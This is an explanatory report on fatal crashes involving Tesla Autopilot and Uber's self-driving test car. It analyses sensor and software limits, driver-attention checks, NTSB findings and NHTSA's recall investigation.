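Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, thought it "very likely" that this would have prevented Brown's death. According to a transcript published by Electrek, he reasoned that the radar would have detected a large metal object where the list contained no sign. His reasoning is sound if the radar software would have kept the trailer's echo and judged the collision nearly certain in time.

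### Delray Beach, March 2019

At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a 50-year-old man was driving his Model 3 to work on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach. A truck leaving a farm slowed for a stop sign but did not stop, and crossed the highway in front of him at about 11 mph. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the car was travelling at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. The driver switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and automatic steering 2.4 seconds later. For the last 7.7 seconds before the impact, the car detected no force on the steering wheel.

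He had much less time than Brown. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint, at least 12.8 metres from the front of the truck. At 11 mph the truck took about 2.6 seconds to travel that far, so it had been in the car's path for only about that long. Stopping from 69 mph takes 59 metres even with hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared. Without braking, the car would cover that distance in 1.9 seconds, so a driver who needed a second to react would have had to start reacting before the truck reached his lane to stop in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to act. That is probably right, because the truck was already failing to stop at its stop sign, but he would have had little time to spare.

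It was still dark at the time of the second crash, so a bright sky cannot have hidden the trailer. There was no street lighting near the junction, and the trailer had reflective tape along its lower edge. Tesla told investigators that the vision system had not consistently detected and tracked the truck, and that no camera detection ever matched the radar data. The crash therefore suggests that the side view and the crossing movement mattered more than the white paint, although darkness can also obscure an outline.

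Much of the equipment had changed since 2016. The Model 3 had eight cameras, three of them facing forward, and Tesla no longer worked with Mobileye. But the emergency braking was still not designed for crossing traffic or for preventing crashes at high speed. It also still required the camera and the radar to agree, although Tesla had announced in 2016 that radar alone would be enough. Tesla had evidently abandoned that plan or limited it to other situations.

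Crossing traffic is hard for any such system. If the car waits until a truck is in its lane, it may have too little time to brake. At Delray Beach, it would have had about 0.7 seconds to detect the trailer and start braking hard. If the car acts earlier, it has to predict whether the truck will stop, and most trucks that approach a stop sign do. In research that NHTSA sponsored before the first crash, test cars usually recognised a crossing vehicle very late or not at all. The researchers warned that attempts to brake for such vehicles had to be balanced against more false alarms.

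Like the 2016 crash, the 2019 crash happened on a highway with cross traffic. The 5-mile stretch around the site had 34 side roads and driveways. Tesla had designed Autopilot for roads without cross traffic, but the software still let the driver turn it on there.

### Hands on the wheel as a sign of attention

Tesla's system measured torque, the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, to check that the driver was paying attention. Even the weight of resting hands was enough. If the car detected no torque for long enough, it displayed a message. According to NHTSA, a chime followed 15 seconds later, and a louder one 10 seconds after that. If the driver still did not respond within another five seconds, the car gradually slowed down.

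The time before the first message was much shorter by the second crash. The table gives the rules for speeds around 70 mph and the distance a car covers before the driver gets a warning.

| Rule | Hands off before first warning | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla version 7.1, at Williston | 1 to 5 minutes | 1.2 to 5.8 miles |
| Tesla version 8, from September 2016 | 2 to 3 minutes | 2.3 to 3.5 miles |
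| Tesla in March 2019, at Delray Beach | About 25 seconds | 0.5 miles |
| UN rule for lane-keeping systems, planned for 2018 | 15 seconds | 0.3 miles |

On his last trip, Brown received the first message seven times and the first chime six times, but never the second chime. The car also detected his hands on the wheel seven times, so he seems to have touched it mainly when prompted. Each touch satisfied the check and restarted the sequence, though he was hardly steering.

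Version 8 would not necessarily have warned Brown before the crash. The system also counted use of the cruise-control lever as a sign of engagement, and he had used it 111 seconds before the impact. With a two-minute limit, the next message would have been due nine seconds after the impact. The 2019 schedule would have warned him about a minute and a half before the crash.

Another change in version 8 might have mattered more. According to the NTSB, a driver who received three warnings would lose automatic steering for an hour or until he restarted the car. Brown received seven warnings, so he would have lost it well before he reached the truck, unless he had learned to touch the wheel sooner. NHTSA describes a milder rule that applied only to drivers who didn't respond adequately to warnings, and Brown did respond to his.

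None of this could help at Delray Beach, because the driver's hands were off the wheel for only 7.7 seconds, less than Tesla's limit of 25 seconds and the UN's limit of 15. A five-second limit would have produced a warning, but it would also interrupt many drivers who were watching the road. The NTSB took the lack of steering-wheel torque as a sign of disengagement, "likely due to overreliance" on Autopilot. The torque reading alone is weak evidence of that. The fact that he did not brake or steer is better evidence that he was not watching, though it does not show why. His wife described him as vigilant when he used the system.

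More fundamentally, steering-wheel torque indicates whether a driver's hands are on the wheel, but driving depends mostly on the eyes. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message on his phone, or watch the road with his hands in his lap. The NTSB called torque a "poor surrogate" for attention. Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo also relied on it, while Cadillac was about to introduce a camera that followed the driver's head.

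### The NTSB's advice and the replies

In September 2017 the NTSB's main recommendations to Tesla and five other makers of partial automation were to design the systems to work only in the conditions they were intended for, and to find a better way to sense whether the driver was paying attention. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that the systems were limited to those conditions.

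Restricting the system to motorways without junctions would have been a surer remedy for these two crashes. No truck turns across the lanes there, so it matters less whether the car can recognise one from the side. Tesla already had much of the information it needed to do this. On the undivided road that Brown took before the highway, the software capped his speed at 5 mph above the limit because it classed the road as "non-preferred". It classed the highway where he died as preferred and would have allowed up to 90 mph there.

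Tesla instead left the choice of road to the driver and stated the limits in the owner's manual. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, objected that very few owners read the manual and that the name "Autopilot" might lead them to think they don't need to pay attention. He also worried about the final stage of the warnings, when the car stops, because stopping in a fast lane may cause a serious collision.

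By January 2020 the five other makers had told the NTSB what they were doing or planning, and the NTSB rated their responses acceptable. Tesla had not officially replied to either recommendation, although it had supplied a diagram of its new warning times. During another investigation, Tesla argued that limits on operating conditions do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It added that drivers could use Autopilot safely on undivided roads as long as they remained attentive. SAE's levels do make the driver responsible for watching the road, so Tesla was right on that point, but the NTSB's recommendations concerned what the car should do when the driver fails to watch, as both drivers in the Florida crashes had.

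NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to develop a verification method and would act if it found a defect. The NTSB rated this response unacceptable, but it has no power to enforce its recommendations.

The NTSB's findings on cause were harsher for the second crash. For both crashes, it named the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation. In 2017 it listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the design allowed prolonged inattention and use outside Tesla's own guidance. In 2020 it added NHTSA's failure to develop the verification method. A month later it adopted *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a report on a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, that incorporates the lessons of both Florida crashes. Tesla did not add stronger checks on Autopilot drivers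 through a recall until 2023.

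## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

The car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 was an automated-driving prototype, not a product with driver assistance. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own sensors and software, which did all the driving on routes the company had mapped. A paid operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber intended the system to be Level 4, but the operator had to watch the road constantly, as a driver must at Level 2.

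The crash is unusually informative because the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes the car's perception log, which lists the labels the software gave Herzberg and the paths it predicted for her.

### The last six seconds

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m., about 115 metres from the nearest crossing. The road was dry and lit by street lights. The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at 44 mph, just under the limit, and she was walking towards that lane from the left.

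| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
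| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer round her; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

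The radar detected her at 107 metres and the lidar at about 99 metres, close to the limit of its range, so neither sensor detected her late.

### Why the label kept changing

The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The NTSB does not explain in detail why the software changed Herzberg's label so often, but her shape was probably a major reason. Someone pushing a bicycle across the road appears from the side as a single object, as tall as a person and as long as a bicycle. Most pedestrians are narrower. A cyclist sits above the wheels and usually rides along the lane, so a car behind detects a narrow outline.

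At long range, lidar returns few points from an object this size. If two labels have nearly equal scores, a few extra points can change which one scores higher. The cameras may have helped little, since their recordings show Herzberg only in the last two seconds before the crash.

The NTSB says the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the design did not consider jaywalkers. This explains the system's prediction of her path better than its failure to label her a pedestrian, because the report also says the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not assume they might intend to cross. Uber had, however, prepared its operators for jaywalkers by using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers.

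### How a new label erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from the object's label and earlier positions. The label suggested a likely goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along it. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever Herzberg's label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new object.

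A single position cannot show movement. The software needed at least two:

sideways speed = change in sideways position ÷ time between the two measurements

Judging by the lane widths in the NTSB's report, Herzberg was about 9 metres from the middle of the car's lane when the radar first detected her. She covered that distance in 5.6 seconds, so she was walking at roughly 1.6 metres per second. With one second of continuous tracking, the car's software could have predicted the collision using even a simple straight-line forecast. The car would still have been about 87 metres away, and a comfortable stop from 44 mph takes about 46 metres by the formula that Vassilev and colleagues use.

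The software also mispredicted her path when it did use her earlier positions. From 4.2 to 3.9 seconds before impact, the label remained "vehicle" and the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, although she had moved about half a metre sideways in that time. It apparently gave more weight to a vehicle's usual goal than to her measured movement, so a stable but wrong label might also have caused a wrong prediction.

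The NTSB gives no reason for discarding the history. Perhaps Uber wanted to avoid mixing up two objects. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car, the car's earlier positions don't help predict where he will go. But the same rule made the software discard the record of Herzberg's movement whenever it changed her label.

The car planned to steer round Herzberg on the right. This would have been reasonable if she had been a stationary object. But she was walking to the right, into the space the car planned to use, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

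### The second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed (a rate called jerk). It then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system did not alert her when it began.

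If braking within those limits could still prevent the crash after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the delay because it was worried about false alarms. That was a reasonable concern. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of them.

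When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. Police found that it could brake at 9 metres per second squared on that road, enough to stop it in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore have stopped the car just short of her. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to build up pressure, the car would have hit her at about 19 mph instead of 39 mph.

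But Uber's limits ruled out such braking even without the delay. Because Uber limited how quickly braking could increase, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, and it had only 1.2 seconds. It would still have hit her at about 30 to 35 mph. The best chance to avoid the crash was in the preceding four seconds, when gentle braking would have been enough.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not give one system priority over the other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. In 17, its system slowed the car enough for her to get clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

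These results look optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the NTSB says the system could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, to 15 mph. Thatcham Research in Britain independently recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### What the operator was doing

Uber's design relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to take over in an emergency. The company required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. The car's inward-facing camera shows that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. In the last three minutes before the impact, she looked down 23 times.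 She last looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

The NTSB concluded that Vasquez's personal phone had distracted her. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip, though the phone was out of the camera's view. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but its data show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said that she had been looking at Uber's messaging app for employees while the show played, according to Fox News. The camera footage shows that she was not watching the road, but not what she was looking at instead.

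Someone watching the road could probably have prevented the crash. In a police test at the site, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and expected to find someone there, which made the colleague easier to spot than Herzberg would have been. The NTSB took into account the curve the car was leaving and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

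The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This is much the same habit as overreliance among ordinary drivers, and it usually develops because a system seldom fails. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Complacency seems an incomplete explanation, however. The show began playing before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply drift during an uneventful drive. Still, 73 trips without a crash may have made it seem safe to break the rule against using a phone.

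### How Uber supervised its operators

Uber could have discovered this behaviour from its video recordings of operators, but managers seldom checked them unless someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, from April 2017 to February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Other violations probably went undetected. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

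Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, which let it run more cars. Uber argued that a new tablet made note-taking easier, but the operator now had to look away from the road to use it. The change also removed a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or told the operator to put down a phone. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people.

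The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs.

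### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier positions when the label changes | Discarded | Kept |
| Pedestrian away from a crossing | No assumed goal | May intend to cross |
| Braking in an emergency | Held back for one second | Immediate, even if only to reduce the impact |
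| Limit on jerk | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Check on the operator's attention | Video, rarely reviewed | Camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor |
| Top test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber replayed the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking early enough to avoid her. Uber ran this test itself, on a case its engineers already knew, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians. Still, the test shows that the car's sensors had collected enough information to prevent this crash.

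According to the NTSB's earlier *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had planned some technical and operational changes before the crash. Uber also reported that removing the delay had not led to more false hard braking, which is encouraging but covers only speeds up to 25 mph. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

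### The criminal case

Prosecutors did not charge Uber, as Streetsblog California (2019) reported, and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries a minimum prison sentence of one year, according to KTNV. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Under the plea agreement, successfully completing probation could reduce her felony to a misdemeanour.

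*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in Vasquez's position to respond instantly. The car's only alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond. But her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, and an attentive operator would have had a few seconds to act.

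## Parked emergency vehicles and the Autopilot recall

Uber could train its operators and dismiss those who broke the rules, but a carmaker has to rely on its customers to keep watching the road. In August 2021 NHTSA, the US safety regulator, began to examine how well this worked at Tesla. Its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists eleven emergency scenes where Teslas with Autopilot or adaptive cruise control on had hit vehicles since January 2018. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked with flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board.

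The inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, PE21020, of about 765,000 cars. In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA22002, the more thorough stage of a defect investigation. In December 2023 the inquiry led to recall 23V838, which covered just over two million cars. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a further query, RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked. Over those years, the focus shifted from the cars' missed detections to their drivers' failure to act.

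### Why a parked fire engine is hard to detect

Radar measures closing speed, from which the software can work out the speed of an object straight ahead:

object's speed = car's speed − closing speed

A parked fire engine is stationary, but so is a bridge, a sign gantry or a metal plate in the road. Height does little to distinguish them at long range, because the underside of a bridge 5 metres above the road is less than 2 degrees above a bumper-mounted radar 150 metres away. Motorways have so many of these objects that makers commonly programmed the software to discard stationary echoes, or at least not to brake for them without confirmation from the camera.

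A car that slows and stops ahead is easier to recognise than a fire engine that was already parked, because the radar has tracked the car while it was moving. Another vehicle may also hide the fire engine until the last moment. In the earliest crash on NHTSA's list, in Culver City, California, in January 2018, a Model S was following another vehicle at about 21 mph. According to the NTSB's report, that vehicle changed lanes a few seconds before the crash. With the lane apparently clear, the Tesla accelerated towards its set speed of 80 mph and hit a parked fire engine at about 31 mph.

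Radar can explain only some of the crashes. Tesla began dropping it in mid-2021, according to NHTSA (2026), but the agency found the same pattern of crashes across all Tesla models and hardware versions.

A camera system has to detect the fire engine and determine that it is stationary and in the car's lane, and each of these is harder than it sounds. Crews often park at an angle to shield the people working, so the image shows neither a normal rear end nor a normal side, and cones, open doors and people cover parts of the outline. Most vehicles ahead on a motorway are moving, and the best visual evidence that one has stopped is that its image grows quickly. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a fire engine 2.5 metres wide fills about 17 pixels at 150 metres. If the car is travelling at 70 mph, the image is only about two pixels wider half a second later.

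It is hard to tell whether a parked emergency vehicle is in the car's lane because these vehicles often stand half on the shoulder. If one sticks out half a metre into the lane 100 metres ahead, the overlap is 5 pixels wide in the camera image. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the lane moves 5 metres sideways over that distance, so a 10 percent error in the estimated curvature shifts the lane's estimated position by half a metre, which is enough to place the vehicle outside it.

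### Flashing lights and the confidence score

The lights that make an emergency vehicle easy for people to notice may make it harder for a detector to recognise. Bright lights cause flare in a camera image, and in *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), led from Ben-Gurion University, found that flashing lights made a detector's confidence score rise and fall, at times below the threshold for reporting a vehicle. They examined seven commercial systems, including a Tesla Model 3 and several dashcams with driver-assistance functions, four widely used detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN), and 14 patterns of emergency lighting.

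When a detection score fluctuates, its average can understate the harm. Suppose a light flashes twice a second and the score stays above the threshold for half of each flash cycle. A camera running at 36 frames a second then alternately gets nine frames with a detection and nine without. A rule that requires ten detections in a row would never confirm the vehicle, although the detector finds it in half the frames. Software that retains a detection for a second, as commercial systems do with traffic signs, would keep track of the vehicle through the frames without a detection.

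Feldman and colleagues tested four existing methods of removing flare and found them too weak or too slow for driving. Their method, Caracetamol, raised the average confidence of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN in detecting a car by 0.20. It also raised the lower bound of the score by 0.33 and reduced the score's fluctuations by the same amount, while processing 30 to 50 frames a second. The gain in the lower bound probably matters most, because the software misses the car when its score is low.

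Flashing lights may have contributed to the Tesla crashes, most of which happened after dark, but NHTSA does not attribute any crash to them in its summaries. Darkness also hides the outline of a vehicle, and drivers are more likely to be tired at night. But the lights can help a car detect an emergency vehicle if its software has been trained to recognize them. In 2021 Tesla released software updates meant to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light, and in October of that year NHTSA demanded details of the updates.

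### How long the drivers had

By June 2022 NHTSA had added six crashes to its original eleven and removed one, in which the parked vehicle was out of traffic and had no lights on. The remaining sixteen crashes all happened on controlled-access highways, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). Tesla designed Autopilot for these roads, so keeping the system off unsuitable roads would not have prevented these crashes, though it might have prevented the two Florida crashes.

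In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, or about 250 metres at 70 mph. In most of the crashes, the car gave a collision warning just before impact, and in about half, automatic emergency braking activated. Many of the cars therefore detected the obstacle, but far too late. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the first impact.

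NHTSA had detailed data from eleven of these cars. None of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before the crash, yet every car had registered hands on the wheel, so by Tesla's own check the drivers were supervising. Only two drivers had received an attention alert in the last five minutes, and four had received none during their final stretch on Autopilot.

For its engineering analysis, NHTSA reviewed a much larger set of 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489 for reasons such as missing data, another driver's fault or Autopilot being off. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three types.

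| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled the automatic steering, apparently without noticing, while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

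| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. At 70 mph, a car travels 156 metres in that time, well over the 99 metres it needs for a comfortable stop on a dry road. Even with only two seconds, a driver who reacts in one second and then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, cuts the impact speed from 70 mph to about 49 mph and the energy by roughly half.

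Few drivers used the time they had to brake or steer. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and 78 percent steered that late or not at all. The obstacle was sometimes a moving vehicle. In July 2023 a Model Y hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, seven years after the similar crash at Williston. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

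The analysis shows that drivers usually had enough time to act before these crashes. It can't be used to measure how often supervision works, because a driver who spots the fire engine and brakes in time doesn't appear in the crash data.

The total number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla's automatic reports mainly cover crashes that set off airbags, belt tensioners or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police record. Most other makers rely on customers' claims, which miss crashes for different reasons. NHTSA therefore did not base its finding on a simple comparison of crash counts.

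NHTSA was less concerned about the opposite error, braking when nothing is ahead. It cited "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" when it closed its inquiry into Teslas that did this, although it did not declare them free of defects. On motorways, then, missed obstacles seem to have done much more harm than false ones. But this partly reflects how makers had balanced the two errors, and a car that braked for every echo from a stationary object would have produced a different record.

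### Why NHTSA blamed driver engagement

The safety of a Level 2 system depends on the driver noticing when it misses an object, so NHTSA asked whether Autopilot's design gave drivers enough help to do so. Failing to detect a parked fire engine was not in itself the defect, because nobody disputed that such systems have limits.

When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry in 2022, it wrote that driver misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the system's design or operation makes the driver's behaviour foreseeable. The crash data supported this. In 37 of 43 crashes with detailed logs, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second. These crashes came from a wider group not limited to emergency scenes. When so many drivers crash while satisfying the hands-on-wheel check, it is hard to put all the blame on them, even though Tesla could argue that ignoring the road is misuse.

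NHTSA also questioned twelve other carmakers and tested some of their systems. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that operated with few restrictions. In the other cars tested, lane centring paused when the driver adjusted the wheel, then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the adjustment and switched off its steering if the driver persisted, which may have taught drivers to leave the wheel alone. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

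NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the analysis, describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

This reasoning is sound but incomplete. If NHTSA had found a defect in detection, it would have had to specify which objects a Level 2 car must recognise and from how far away, and Tesla could have answered each crash with a fix for one more kind of vehicle. But focusing on supervision instead let Tesla settle the case without improving detection, and better supervision can do little for a driver who has less than two seconds to react.

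### Tesla's position and the recall

Tesla did not accept the agency's reasoning. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) stresses that the driver "is the operator of the vehicle" and must keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The report describes the defect in one sentence, saying that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. After seven weeks of meetings, Tesla agreed to a recall to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, calls the recall voluntary.

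NHTSA nevertheless wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion". The two agree on the wording of the defect but not on its cause. Tesla attributes the danger to drivers who misuse a sound product, and the natural remedy is to remind them. NHTSA holds that the product itself led drivers to misuse it, which would also justify limits on where and how Autopilot operates.

The remedy was closer to Tesla's view. Tesla began sending it to cars as an over-the-air software update in December 2023. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five parts of the remedy, each with an evident weakness.

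| Problem | What Tesla changed | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Driver does not notice that automatic steering is off | Optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the lever; an accidental steering override then also cancels cruise control | Off by default on cars already sold, and easy to reverse |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the motorway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | Autopilot still works on these roads |
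| Driver stops paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after activation | Tesla later changed its sensitivity and time window |
| Driver stops paying attention later in the drive | One-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | Affects only drivers who repeatedly fail the checks |
| Driver overlooks the warning | Larger text, higher on the screen (Model 3 and Model Y) | Easier to see, but no earlier |

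None of the five alters what the car detects, so their value depends on whether reminders and penalties make drivers better at catching the car's mistakes.

### Experiments on supervising drivers

Drivers look away for longer when Autopilot is on. In *A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior Around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) analysed drivers' glances around 290 occasions when the drivers switched the system off in ordinary motorway driving. With Autopilot active, 22 percent of their glances down or towards the centre of the dashboard lasted more than two seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels 63 metres in two seconds. The sample covers only the moments around a planned switch to manual driving, so the proportion could well differ in the middle of a long trip.

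The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, tested how drivers respond to reminders. In its September 2024 study, 14 people drove a 2020 Model 3 for about a month each. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. When roughly half of the warnings appeared, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

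The reminders worked very well at getting drivers to nudge the wheel, which was the behaviour they measured. Drivers typically responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated to a more insistent stage. These escalations fell by nearly two thirds after the first week. But drivers were also learning the system's timing, and as the weeks passed they spent more time around the alerts looking away, doing other things or keeping both hands off the wheel. With 14 participants, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase makes sense because drivers had learned that they could stop an alert without watching the road.

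The recall's strongest measure, a one-week suspension of Autopilot, applies only after a series of strikes, which follow escalated or frequent warnings. Under 2 percent of the warnings in the IIHS study escalated. If drivers behave similarly after the recall, someone who nudges the wheel promptly can avoid most strikes without watching the road. The suspension should still deter drivers who ignore warnings altogether, who may well be the most dangerous.

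A better reminder would respond to where the driver is looking, but even that may not be enough. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) reported three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid. The Culver City crash happened in a similar way.

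Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers, or 28 percent, crashed while looking at the object, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. Some of them had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 39 percent, and people on a test track may assume that the researchers will keep them safe. Still, some of the drivers in NHTSA's sixteen crashes may likewise have been watching the fire engine and waiting for the Tesla to brake.

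In normal use, a driver can reasonably expect the car to brake, because it brakes for slower traffic all day. He would gain nothing from the system if he intervened at every approach. But waiting to see whether the car will brake leaves him less time to stop. If he is five seconds from a parked vehicle at 70 mph and waits three seconds, he has 63 metres left, which is less than he needs to stop.

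### Whether the recall worked

Within months of the recall, on 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its engineering analysis and opened a query into whether the remedy worked, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed, none with a reported injury. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of grip and five involved an accidental steering override. All three types had also occurred before the remedy.

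The recall may still have helped. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these types in roughly the year up to August 2023, or about 18 a month. In the four and a half months after the recall began, it counted 20, or fewer than five a month. But the fleet received the update gradually, reports arrive late, and NHTSA called its count preliminary, so some or all of the fall may not be real. To find out, the agency asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy.

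Engineers at NHTSA's research centre covered the cabin camera, as a driver might to defeat it, and found that the update had not changed when the warnings began. They also found that a driver could change the lever setting while driving. Tesla had separately released updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes, and NHTSA thought these might have belonged in the recall.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had installed the remedy on 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, by January 2026. That figure does not measure whether their drivers pay more attention.

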